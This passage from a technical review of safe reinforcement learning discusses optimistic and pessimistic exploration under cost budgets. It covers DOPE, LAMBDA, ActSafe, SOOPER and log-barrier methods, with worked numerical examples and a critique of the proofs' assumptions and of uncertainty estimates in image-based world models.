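(Bura and colleagues write the objective as a quantity to minimise, so their bonus has a minus sign.) The algorithm is doubly optimistic because it raises the reward in step 4 and picks a favourable model in step 5. This model may understate the cost, but the term Hβ_p in step 3 is large enough to cover that error.

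The bonus in step 4 is larger than the uncertainty about reward alone would justify, because it must also compensate for the pessimistic constraint, which may exclude the best policy. Suppose that H = 10, d = 5 and d_b = 1, and that the best policy costs exactly 5 and has a penalty of 1. Its pessimistic cost is then 6, so it is not allowed. But the agent may use it in 80% of episodes and the safe seed in the rest, because 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 (treating the safe seed as fully explored). This mixture can earn up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 less than the best policy. The bonus applies in only 80% of episodes, so it must be 2/0.8 = 2.5 to ensure that the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the best policy's true reward. That is H/(d − d_b) = 10/4 times the penalty, which matches step 4 apart from the factor of 3.

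Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy used in training is within budget. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

S H³ √(A K) / (d − d_b)

The opening phase with the safe seed lasts on the order of S²AH⁴/(d − d_b)² episodes. One of their test problems is a media player that must keep its buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast but expensive connection. It has 21 states and 2 actions, with the same H, d and d_b as the example above. The formula gives about 550,000 episodes for this tiny problem, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

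In simulations averaged over 20 runs, DOPE never exceeded the budget, while the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues exceeded it substantially. DOPE also stopped using the safe seed much earlier than OptPess-LP did. The regret bound gets worse as the safe seed's cost approaches the budget, but in the experiments seeds with costs closer to the budget gave slightly lower regret, presumably because they earn more reward while in use.

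Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a small gap in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the penalty never rise as data arrive, but DOPE's penalty can. They fix this with a slightly larger penalty, and their own version of DOPE lowers H³ in the regret bound to H^2.5. This improvement applies to very long runs, because the new penalty includes a term of at least 10,000H²S² divided by the number of visits to a state-action pair. For the media player, that term alone stays above 10, the highest possible cost of an episode, until the pair has been visited 44 million times.

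*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) goes beyond the tabular setting to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In this setting too, the pessimistic constraint may have no solution early in training.

### LAMBDA

LAMBDA, the agent of As and colleagues, applies the same principle to a neural world model, using the shortcut of a maximum over a few sampled models. One update has these steps:

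1. Take 32 stored sequences of 50 steps and infer the latent state at each step, which gives 1,600 starting states.
2. Draw five models from an approximate posterior, a distribution over network weights that fit the data. LAMBDA builds it from the weights that training passes through.
3. From each starting state, imagine 15 steps in each model under the current policy.
4. For each model, estimate the long-run reward from the imagined rewards and the reward critic, and the long-run cost from the imagined costs and the cost critic.
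5. Keep the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates.
6. Train the critics on these estimates, and use them to adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.

LAMBDA makes 100 updates between real episodes, which adds up to 12 million imagined steps for each episode of 1,000 real ones.

Since the critics learn from the highest estimates, the cost critic's prediction at the end of an imagined trajectory already includes a worst case for what follows, possibly from a different model. Over a long episode, the cost estimate therefore resembles the cost if an opponent could switch models along the way, which is more pessimistic than the worst of five whole-episode simulations.

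To enforce the budget, LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian. Write g = J_c(π) − d for the amount by which the pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, λ_k for the current multiplier and μ_k for a positive step size that never decreases. The policy maximises J(π) − Ψ(π), where

Ψ = λ_k g + (μ_k / 2) g²  if λ_k + μ_k g ≥ 0

Ψ = −λ_k² / (2μ_k)  otherwise

The formula comes from a game in which the policy maximises J(π) − λg and an opponent picks λ ≥ 0 to make that as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make λ arbitrarily large, so the objective drops abruptly to minus infinity. The augmented version smooths this drop by charging the opponent (λ − λ_k)²/(2μ_k) for moving away from the current multiplier. The opponent's best reply is λ = max(0, λ_k + μ_k g), which is the multiplier update described earlier, and substituting it back gives Ψ. (The paper prints the charge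 without the 2, but its other formulas need it.)

The slope of Ψ is the price that the policy pays for one more unit of cost. With a budget of 25, λ_k = 0.10 and μ_k = 0.01, it compares with the ordinary Lagrangian as follows:

| Pessimistic cost | Price, ordinary Lagrangian | Price, augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

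The augmented penalty weight responds immediately to the current gap between cost and budget, while the ordinary weight changes only at the next multiplier update. This immediate response is the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added to damp oscillations. The augmented weight is zero when the cost is well below the budget.

LAMBDA starts with λ at 10⁻⁶ and μ at 5 × 10⁻⁹, so it barely penalizes cost early in training. During that period the agent is optimistic about reward and hardly constrained, however pessimistic its cost estimate is. As et al. describe safety throughout training, not just at the end, as an open problem.

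### The two ablations

Yarden As and colleagues tested the principle by averaging the five models' estimates of reward and cost instead of taking the highest. The averaging agent generally found policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to learn PointButton1. But averaging removes optimism and pessimism together, so the failure on PointButton1 could have come from too little exploration or from poor estimates of cost. A full test would also need an agent that is optimistic only about reward and one that is pessimistic only about cost.

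Other agents provide separate evidence for optimism about reward and pessimism about cost. The pendulum experiment by Curi and colleagues supports optimism in a task without a safety constraint. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tests pessimism on its own, with an agent that seeks out uncertain states for ten episodes and only then plans for reward. On a pendulum with a forbidden region, the pessimistic agent took no unsafe steps during learning, while a version that planned with the mean model took some. The pessimistic agent also ended with less reward.

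In their other ablation, As and colleagues removed the constraint from LAMBDA and kept the optimism. On PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the full agent earned as much reward as the unconstrained one while meeting the budget. The main text describes the rewards as similar on the harder PointGoal2 too, but an appendix lists PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1 as exceptions. This ablation measures how much reward the agent loses by meeting the constraint. It does not test pessimism, because an agent that constrained the *average* predicted cost might have done equally well.

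### Best and worst models that contradict each other

LAMBDA may take its reward estimate from one model and its cost estimate from another. Suppose one plausible model has a dry floor, where a policy reaches 20 goals at a cost of 5, and another has a slippery floor, where it reaches 8 goals at a cost of 24. LAMBDA scores the policy as 20 goals at a cost of 24, a combination that occurs in neither model.

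This does not make the policy unsafe, since its cost is within a budget of 25 on both floors. It can waste effort, because the agent may prefer this policy to one that reliably reaches 15 goals. If the floor is slippery, though, the agent will learn this on its first trips. DOPE avoids the contradiction by evaluating reward and cost in one model, but this requires the extra term in its cost penalty.

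### Optimism pushes the agent to the limit of its cost estimate

Where more reward comes with more cost, a reward-seeking agent uses the whole budget, and its only safety margin is whatever the pessimistic estimate adds to the true cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) makes this explicit. Its agent moves in an optimistic direction by

η = min(η_KL, r/s)

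where η_KL is the largest step allowed, r is the remaining room under the cost limit, and s is the estimated rise in cost per unit of step. If the cost doesn't rise in that direction, the agent takes the largest step, and if there is no room left and the cost would rise, it takes none. With r = 10, s = 2 and η_KL = 8, the step is 5 and uses up all the room. If the cost really rises by 3 per unit, the agent ends up 5 over the limit.

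Optimism also affects where the agent goes. Suppose a familiar route has a reward of 10, and five models predict rewards of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 for an unfamiliar one, with costs between 12 and 24. An agent that averages the predictions expects a reward of 9 from the unfamiliar route, so it stays on the familiar one. An optimistic agent uses the highest prediction, 13, and takes the unfamiliar route, since even the highest predicted cost is within a budget of 25. Reward predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, and the cost estimate is least reliable in the same places. This is harmless if the cost bound is calibrated, but if the bound is only the highest of five samples, optimism steers the agent toward the cases where that maximum is most likely to be too low.

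### Reward does not always lead to the data that safety needs

The best policy may be safe in reality but not under the worst plausible model. Before using it, the agent needs data that lower the policy's worst-case cost, and those data may lie where even optimistic estimates of reward are low. *ActSafe* argues that optimism about reward doesn't address this need.

DOPE's proof seems to contradict this, since DOPE adds a bonus only to reward and still approaches the best policy. The difference lies in the size of the bonus. Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot knows the reward of every route:

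| Route | Reward | Estimated cost | Penalty | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Familiar road | 12 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Corridor | 20 | 10 | 115 | 125 |

The corridor is the best route if its estimated cost is right. The robot is allowed to use it in one episode out of six and the safe seed in the others, for an average pessimistic cost of 25. That mixture earns 5 on average, so an agent that is optimistic only about reward takes the road, which earns 12. The agent never collects data in the corridor, so the penalty stays at 115.

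With DOPE's scaling and a highest possible reward of 20, the bonus is 20/(25 − 5) = 1 times the penalty. The corridor now counts as 135 and the mixture as 24.2, so the robot tries the corridor in one episode out of six. This stays within the budget, which limits only the average cost, but each of those trips costs 125 if the worst plausible model is right.

LAMBDA has no such bonus. It uses the highest reward predicted by any of its sampled models, and in this example they all predict 20. Its policy is also a Gaussian around a single action in each state, which suits small variations better than an occasional change of route. Wendl and colleagues instead reward the agent directly for the model's uncertainty, which gives it a reason to gather data even where it expects little reward from the task.

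## Guarantees of safety during learning, and what they assume

An agent that gets a bonus for visiting uncertain places will go wherever its cost estimate allows, so the estimate has to be reliable from the first episode. Most algorithms for CMDPs aim only for a final policy that meets the budget. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) ran LAMBDA and the model-free Constrained Policy Optimization on Safety Gym tasks. Both needed about 1.5 million training steps, or 1,500 episodes, to bring their costs within budget.

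The stronger guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n

where πₙ is the policy that the agent uses in episode n. The probability applies to all episodes together. If each policy had a separate 1% chance of being unsafe, 300 policies in a row would all be safe less than 5% of the time. The proofs avoid this build-up by tying all the risk to one event, which is that the true dynamics fall outside the plausible set. As long as they stay inside, every policy is safe.

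This guarantee still limits only the expected cost of an episode. A stricter kind covers every state the agent visits. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent learns a safety score for each state and must keep it above a threshold h. It accepts a new state s if a state s′ that it already accepts has a lower bound l(s′) on its score with

l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

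where L limits how fast the score can change with distance. If the score is the clearance to the nearest wall, with l(s′) = 1 metre, h = 0.3 metres and L = 1, the agent may go up to 0.7 metres from s′. This rule needs an agent that can confine its movements to accepted states, which is hard for a fast robot with noisy dynamics. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both leave this kind of safety to future work.

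### What the proofs assume

An agent has to act before it has any data, so it needs at least one starting policy that is known to be safe. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, assumes a set of starting policies whose true cost is within budget, which might come from a simulator or demonstrations. Wendl and colleagues assume more about their single safe policy. It must meet the budget under every model in the initial plausible set, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best policy. The second condition is demanding. A policy that always takes a wide detour may be safe from the starting point, but if another policy has already driven the robot into a narrow gap, the safe policy has to get it out at least as safely as the best policy would.

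The proofs also need a calibrated model, whose error bars contain the true dynamics at every state and action and in every episode. For a Gaussian process, Vignola and colleagues give the required width in standard deviations as

βₙ = B + √( 2 (Γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)) )

Here m is the number of state dimensions. Γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much the model's uncertainty could have been reduced by the best possible choice of the same number of data points. With B = 1, m = 4, δ = 0.1 and Γ = 10, the error bars must extend 6.4 standard deviations to each side. If Γ rises to 40, they must extend 10.5. The standard deviations shrink as data arrive, so the bars can still become narrower.

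B comes from the kernel condition, which limits the complexity of the dynamics. Data from one place say nothing about another unless something connects the two. A kernel k(z, z′) is a function that specifies this connection for any two state-action pairs z and z′, usually with high values for pairs that are close together. The condition requires the difference between the true dynamics and the designer's prior guess to be a combination of kernel functions centred on different points. It also requires the size of this combination, in a norm that the kernel defines, to be at most B. If g is one component of the difference, it follows that

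|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ B √( k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) )

With the common kernel exp(−distance²/2), distances in metres, and B = 2, g can change by at most 0.2 between two points 10 centimetres apart. A floor that turns from concrete to ice along a sharp line violates the condition for every B, because the dynamics are discontinuous there. The designer must know B in advance. If the chosen value is too small, the error bars are too narrow and the algorithm does not detect this.

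ActSafe and the method of Wendl and colleagues also assume Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a small change in the state or action can change the next state and the cost.

Finally, the proofs assume independent Gaussian noise with a known variance that is the same everywhere. A robot whose wheels slip more on wet floors violates this, although As and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to noise that varies between states. Wendl and colleagues tested a different violation by adding uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. Their agent stayed within budget in all tasks.

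### ActSafe: enlarging the set of safe policies

Write Pₙ(π) for the worst-case estimate of policy π's cost after n episodes. The policies that are safe under every plausible model are those with

Pₙ(π) ≤ d

If the model is calibrated, all of them are safe in reality. Data from one policy also reduce the uncertainty about similar policies, which can bring new ones into the set. Here are invented worst-case costs for four ways of driving round a hazard, with a budget of 25:

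| Policy | True cost | At the start | After 5 episodes | After 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 5 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Moderate turn | 10 | 24 | 15 | 11 |
| Tight turn | 15 | 40 | 24 | 17 |
| Straight past the edge | 22 | 70 | 45 | 24 |

At the start the agent may use only the detour and the moderate turn. After five episodes of moderate turns, it has learned enough about the floor near the hazard to be allowed the tight turn, and after five tight turns it may take the straight route. If it had kept to the detour, it would have learned little about that part of the floor.

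ActSafe therefore works in two stages:

1. From the safe set, choose the policy whose trajectories pass through the most model uncertainty, ignoring reward. The agent evaluates each policy in the plausible model that makes this total largest.
2. Run the policy for one episode, then update the model and the safe set.
3. After n* episodes, stop exploring and choose the policy in the safe set with the best reward.

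For the proof, As and colleagues define the safe set step by step. A new policy π joins if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D(π, π′) is an upper limit on how much more π can cost than π′. Leaving out caps that matter only for large differences, it is

D(π, π′) = E[ Σₜ ( L_c + T C_max L_f / σ_noise ) ‖π(sₜ) − π′(sₜ)‖ ]

with the states taken from episodes under π′. T is the number of steps in an episode, C_max the highest cost of a step, and L_c and L_f the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics.

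The true cost of π is at most the true cost of π′ plus D, and the true cost of π′ is at most Pₙ(π′). So π is within budget, and the same argument proves that every later addition is too.

The additions can be extremely small, though. With T = 100, a noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, two policies whose actions differ by x at every step have a D of 100 × 1,001x, or about 100,000x. If the existing policy has a worst-case cost of 24, the remaining budget of 1 allows a new policy's actions to differ from its actions by only 0.00001. Lowering the worst-case cost to 15 leaves a budget of 10, which raises the allowed difference to 0.0001.

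The theorem has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, ActSafe is within budget in every episode. And once the number of exploration episodes n* satisfies

n* / (Γ β⁴) ≥ (H + 1) T⁶ C⁴ G / ε²

the agent can choose a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy in the *reachable* set. This set contains every policy that H successive enlargements could add if the agent knew all costs to within ε. The terms have these effects:

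| Term | Meaning | Effect on the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Accepted loss of reward, and accuracy of the cost estimates | Halving it multiplies the number by at least 4 |
| H | Number of successive enlargements | Roughly proportional to H + 1 |
| T | Steps per episode | Doubling it multiplies the number by at least 64 |
| C | (1 + √m) times the largest of the highest reward, the highest cost and the prior uncertainty σ₀ | Doubling it multiplies the number by at least 16 |
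| G | m σ₀² / ln(1 + σ₀²/σ_noise²), which compares prior uncertainty with noise | Roughly proportional |
| Γ and β | Information gain and width of the error bars after n* episodes | Both grow with n*, which raises the number further |

The right-hand side is 7 × 10¹⁸ for Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes if there are four state dimensions, the noise is 0.1, H = 9, ε = 10, and the highest reward, the highest cost and σ₀ are all 1. The proof also divides C by the noise, which multiplies the right-hand side by another 10,000. The theorem shows that a finite number of episodes is enough, but that number is too large to help plan an experiment.

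The restriction to reachable policies can also exclude safe policies. A robot may be safe if it stops before a gap or jumps it at full speed, but fall in at any speed in between. An agent that starts with the stopping policy and enlarges its safe set in small steps will never reach the jumping policy.

### SOOPER: handing over to a known safe policy

ActSafe has to certify a whole policy before the episode starts. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, checks each action during the episode. It relies on one safe policy, which they call the prior policy. At step t the learned policy proposes an action aₜ, and the agent calculates

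Φ = c_{<t} + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far. Q is the pessimistic future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, and it includes the uncertainty penalty. If Φ is below d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Here is one episode with invented numbers and a budget of 25, leaving out discounting:

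| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | Φ | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Learned policy |
| 200 | 4 | 9 | 13 | Learned policy |
| 400 | 10 | 11 | 21 | Learned policy |
| 401 | 10 | 16 | 26 | Prior policy |
| 1,000 | 17 | – | – | Prior policy |

The check at step 400 showed that the robot could take that step and then let the prior policy finish the episode for an expected total cost of at most 21. At step 401, the learned policy's action would take the robot into a gap where the model has little data. Getting out with the prior policy could add 16, which would bring the total to 26, so the robot does not enter. The prior policy finishes the episode instead, adding 7 for a final total of 17.

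The agent thus always keeps enough of the budget in reserve for the prior policy. It can still visit places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy can take over from there. The learned policy must not regain control after the prior policy takes over, because Q is estimated for following the prior policy to the end.

The safety theorem guarantees that SOOPER stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, under the assumptions above and with the theoretical penalty weight. The proof relies on the penalised estimate being at least as high as the worst case. However, the budget limits the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 500 steps into the episode counts for less than 0.01. Wendl and colleagues measure undiscounted costs in their experiments, which is a stricter test than the theorem covers.

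SOOPER trains the learned policy inside the model without a constraint. A simulated episode ends as soon as Φ reaches the budget, and the agent then receives the lowest plausible reward that the prior policy would earn from that state. If the prior policy would earn 4 from there and a safe alternative would earn 9, the agent learns to take the alternative. The objective also includes the uncertainty bonus. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent got no training signal that it was triggering hand-overs, and its costs remained high on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car.

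### Why earlier results covered only the final policy

ActSafe ignores reward during its n* exploration episodes and may collect none in them. Its theorem can therefore bound only the reward lost by its final policy (simple regret). Other methods for continuous states that enlarge the safe set before optimizing reward have the same limitation. The guarantee for SAILR, an earlier method that also hands over to a backup policy, depends on hand-overs becoming rare. Wendl and colleagues point out that nobody had given conditions under which this happens.

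SOOPER pursues reward and information in the same episodes, so its proof can count the loss in all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over N episodes, measured against the best safe policy, grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the information gain after about N log N steps. The proof divides the loss in each episode into a part from imperfect planning and a part from hand-overs that a better model would have avoided. Both are at most a multiple of the model's uncertainty along the route that the robot actually drives. Driving the route reduces that uncertainty, so large losses cannot continue indefinitely.

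If Γ stayed constant, this bound would grow as √N, like UCRL's. But Γ grows, and the average loss per episode is guaranteed to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is only 10 after ten million episodes. The kernel in the earlier example meets this condition in the long run because its information gain grows like a power of log N, but rougher kernels may not. DOPE already bounded the total loss for problems with finitely many states, so the advance here is extending such a bound to continuous state spaces.

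### SOOPER's experiments

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. In the race car task, the training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. Across five tasks from Safety Gym, the RWRL control suite and the race car simulator, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The comparison included SAILR and two standard CMDP algorithms, all starting from the same prior policies. Each cost measurement averaged 128 episodes, which suits a guarantee about expected cost but can hide single bad episodes.

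Three further experiments changed the source of the prior policy or the observations:

- On a cart-pole task the agent saw only three consecutive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. It learned its dynamics model on the output of an image encoder that had been trained beforehand, stayed within budget and came close to the best possible reward.
- On PointGoal1 the prior policy came from a fixed dataset of 2 million transitions and an offline method based on *MOPO*. SOOPER stayed within budget and outperformed all the other methods.
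- A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout learning.

The race car is the most convincing test because real delays and friction do not satisfy the proof's assumptions. But five safe runs are weak evidence that the failure probability δ is small. Even if 45% of runs were unsafe, all five would be safe about 5% of the time.

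The race car trial also had no version without pessimism. Vignola and colleagues later ran such a comparison on a race car, with an ensemble of networks and three seeds. Their agent stayed safe when it enforced the constraint for every member of the ensemble, but incurred higher costs during training when it used only the average estimate.

The prior policy also helps the agent learn the task. In another PointGoal1 experiment, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and replaced the prior policy as the backup with a simple rule that brakes the robot. The robot still met the constraint but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch did not solve the task within 200 episodes, whichever backup they used.

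### Log barriers: keeping each policy update feasible

A definition of safe policies does not tell the training algorithm how to search among them. With a Lagrange multiplier, the search often passes through policies that are over budget, and the agent may use one of them in the real environment. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed an optimiser, LB-SGD, that approaches the constraint only from the safe side. CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning), the method of As and colleagues in the 2024 paper cited at the start, applies it to a world model learned from images. The agent maximises

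J(π) + η log( d − max over b of J_c(π, b) )

where the maximum is over the members of an ensemble and η is a small positive number. (The paper prints a minus sign before η, which would push a reward-maximising agent toward the limit.)

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the worst predicted cost approaches the budget. The marginal penalty on cost is η divided by the remaining budget. With η = 1 and a budget of 25, this penalty is 0.1 at a cost of 15, 1 at 24 and 10 at 24.9.

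A high price alone would not stop a large update from jumping over the limit. LB-SGD therefore restricts the length of each update to

α / ( 2|θ| + √(αM) )

where α is the room left under the limit, θ is the rate at which the cost changes in the direction of the update, and M limits how fast that rate can itself change. This ensures that one update uses at most half of the remaining room. Take α = 10, θ = 4 and M = 10. The update can then have a length of at most 0.56, which raises the cost by no more than 3.8. With α = 1 the greatest length is 0.09 and the cost rises by at most 0.4. The policy can keep approaching the limit without crossing it.

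Usmanova and colleagues prove that all updates stay feasible with high probability. They assume a starting point strictly inside the limit, known smoothness constants and noise of known size. Close to the limit, the algorithm needs many measurements per update, because a small error in the estimated distance to the limit changes the penalty a great deal. In the general case, the total number of measurements grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the accepted error, so halving ε multiplies the number by 128.

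As and colleagues tested CERL on three Safety Gym tasks with camera images and extra obstacles. Of the three methods compared, only CERL stayed within budget throughout training, though LAMBDA earned slightly more reward on one task by the end. CERL and LAMBDA differ in both their optimisers and their uncertainty estimates, so this result does not show which difference mattered. The later ActSafe experiments are more informative, since replacing ActSafe's log barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian led to violations during learning.

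The barrier controls only the cost that the models predict, so it gives no protection against a hazard that none of the models predicts. When new data reveal a danger, the predicted cost of the current policy may jump above the budget, where the logarithm is undefined. As and colleagues acknowledge that LB-SGD's assumptions are hard to satisfy, which makes a formal guarantee practically impossible.

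### From the theorems to the implementations

Both theorems assume a calibrated model, and a Gaussian process is calibrated if the kernel condition holds with the stated B. For larger tasks, ActSafe and SOOPER use ensembles of neural networks instead, and no proof shows that these are calibrated. The ActSafe and SOOPER papers point to methods that use data to recalibrate a network's error bars, but like conformal calibration, these methods do not ensure that the error bars hold at every state and action.

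The implementations also approximate the maximum over plausible models. In its experiments with Gaussian processes, ActSafe simulates several random trajectories and takes the highest cost among them. With images, it adds an uncertainty penalty whose weight the designer tunes. Vignola and colleagues note that the original guarantees no longer hold with such heuristics. Their theorem covers the algorithm they run with Gaussian processes, if it draws enough samples, but not the ensemble version they run on the race car.

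ActSafe's practical version also changes the safe set. It accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within budget, even if no similar policy is already in the set. As and colleagues call this the more conservative choice, but that does not follow from the definitions, because a policy unlike any in the set can still be safe under every plausible model. The change does not compromise safety if the model is calibrated, but the theorem about reward no longer applies directly. The reward stage also differs, because the theorem is about the policy with the best worst-case reward, while the implementation uses the policy with the best optimistic reward.

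The largest departure from the assumptions is that ActSafe's image agent has no safe seed. It starts with random network weights, so no policy is known to be safe. ActSafe therefore gives it a warm-up period of 200,000 steps to collect data without enforcing the budget. This is 4% of the 5 million training steps, or 200 full episodes. If the robot spent 60 steps of each episode in hazards, it would accumulate 12,000 unsafe steps before the safe phase began. ActSafe justifies the warm-up as a stand-in for data that a real robot could collect under supervision. If that robot could injure people, its supervisors would have to prevent accidents during the warm-up, because the agent would not yet be constrained to avoid them.

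## Measuring uncertainty in world models learned from images

A robot with only a camera never observes its state directly. One image does not show how fast the robot is moving or what lies behind a box, so the agent has to construct a state from all the images it has seen. LAMBDA failed to learn Safety Gym's pushing task because the box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, the agent learned the task and met the budget. An uncertainty penalty for such a robot has to measure the model's uncertainty about a state that the model itself constructed.

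### The recurrent state space model

LAMBDA, ActSafe and the image version of CAP all use the recurrent state space model (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced together with a planning agent called PlaNet. The RSSM's latent state, a compressed description of the situation, has two parts. The deterministic part h is a memory of past latent states and actions. The stochastic part z is drawn at random, so the model can represent several possible outcomes. In the version that Berger and colleagues train, h has 200 numbers and z has 30, while a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288.

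Several networks work with this state:

- The encoder takes the memory and the new image and outputs a distribution over z.
- The transition network predicts the same distribution from the memory alone, without the new image.
- Further networks predict the image, the reward and, in safe agents, the cost from the latent state.

While the robot acts, the encoder corrects the latent state at every step. Imagined rollouts have no images, so the transition network predicts each state from its previous prediction, without correction from the encoder.

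Training favours latent states from which the model can reconstruct the images, rewards and costs, and transitions that agree with the encoder. Write o for an image, q for the encoder's distribution and p for the model's predictions. Leaving out the memory h to keep the formula short, training maximises

Σₜ E[ ln p(oₜ | zₜ) + ln p(rₜ | zₜ) + ln p(cₜ | zₜ) − KL( q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ]

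KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two equal distributions and grows as they differ. Suppose z has one component, and the encoder gives it a mean of 1.2 and the transition network a mean of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is then 2. If the transition network predicted a standard deviation of 0.2 instead, the divergence would be only 0.82. The network therefore learns to predict a spread that matches its typical error on the training data. That spread need not widen where there are no data, so a single RSSM does not reliably measure epistemic uncertainty.

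### Three sources of epistemic uncertainty

LAMBDA uses SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian), which obtains many models from one training run. A network's weights keep moving during training because each update uses a different random batch of data. SWAG saves the weights at intervals, fits a Gaussian to them and draws new sets of weights from it. If one weight had the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in five saves, SWAG would draw new values for it from a Gaussian with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

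SWAG normally assumes a fixed dataset and uses only snapshots from the end of training. A reinforcement learning agent keeps collecting data, so As and colleagues use a running average that gradually reduces the influence of old weights. LAMBDA waits 500 updates, then takes a snapshot every 200 updates, and each new snapshot multiplies the influence of the earlier ones by 0.8. With 100 updates per episode, a snapshot loses about 90% of its influence in 20 episodes. The learning rate also cycles, rising to five times its base value, to make the weights pass through more varied solutions.

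As and colleagues chose SWAG because it needs less computation and memory than an ensemble. The agent trains one model, although it simulates trajectories separately with each of its five samples. Training for a million steps took about 18 hours on one graphics card, while the Point robot would need half an hour to collect that data in real time.

How much the weights move during training is an imperfect guide to missing data. If a weight matters only in a corner the robot has never seen, no training example changes it, so it has the same value in every snapshot and SWAG gives it no spread. Separately initialised networks would have different values for this weight and could disagree about the corner. The problem is less extreme in real networks, where most weights affect many situations.

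ActSafe trains an ensemble of several complete RSSMs. At each imagined step, every member predicts the next latent state, and As and colleagues use the variance of these predictions as the squared uncertainty σ². ActSafe assigns the step a cost of c + λ‖σ‖ and continues the rollout from the prediction of a randomly chosen member. Comparing the predictions makes sense only if the members share latent coordinates, since two models trained separately could represent the same scene with different numbers. Training computation and memory grow roughly in proportion to the number of RSSMs.

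Limited compute can force researchers to train ensemble members less than the original model. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), which studies world models built on fixed image features, trains an ensemble of three predictors, each with about 5% of the original model's training updates and 21% of its episodes. Their one-step errors on new data are 2.2 to 2.4 times as large as the original's, so the disagreement meant to reveal the original model's errors comes from much weaker models.

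The image version of CAP keeps a single RSSM and adds five small networks, an idea from the exploration agent Plan2Explore. Each network predicts the next z from the memory and the action, and the variance between their predictions sets the penalty. The RSSM alone generates the rollouts, and the small networks only assess its steps. Ma and colleagues describe CAP's computational overhead as negligible. Planning still takes a lot of computation because 1,000 sequences of 12 actions over 10 rounds require 120,000 imagined steps for every decision.

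### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger and colleagues tested whether this kind of disagreement still indicates error in long rollouts. They trained RSSMs from camera images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping, and walking at running speed. They used five random seeds per task and trained each run for a million steps. A version in which z consists of categorical variables gave similar results to the Gaussian version.

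The experimenters measured the disagreement among five one-step predictors. For each run, they picked ten familiar starting states, where the predictors disagreed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where the predictors disagreed most. From each state they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, with the trained policy choosing the actions. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the true body positions with positions that an extra network decoded from the latent states. As a control, they gave the model a new image at every step, so it predicted only one step ahead.

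| Rollout | Starting state | Error in body position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination only | Familiar | Grows | Stays low |
| Imagination only | Unfamiliar | Grows | Starts high, soon falls to the familiar level |
| New image at every step | Familiar | Stays low | Not compared |
| New image at every step | Unfamiliar | Starts high, then falls | Not compared |

The control condition shows that the decoding network was accurate enough for the comparison. The high initial error in unfamiliar states also supports using disagreement for single steps.

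Two-dimensional plots of the latent states suggest why disagreement fails later in a rollout. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states moved toward the paths most common in the training data, a pattern that Berger and colleagues call an attractor. Once a rollout reaches these paths, each further step is familiar, so the predictors agree even though the real robot would be in a different state. By contrast, when a probabilistic ensemble trained on HalfCheetah's joint positions and speeds started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. The plots are only qualitative evidence, as the researchers point out.

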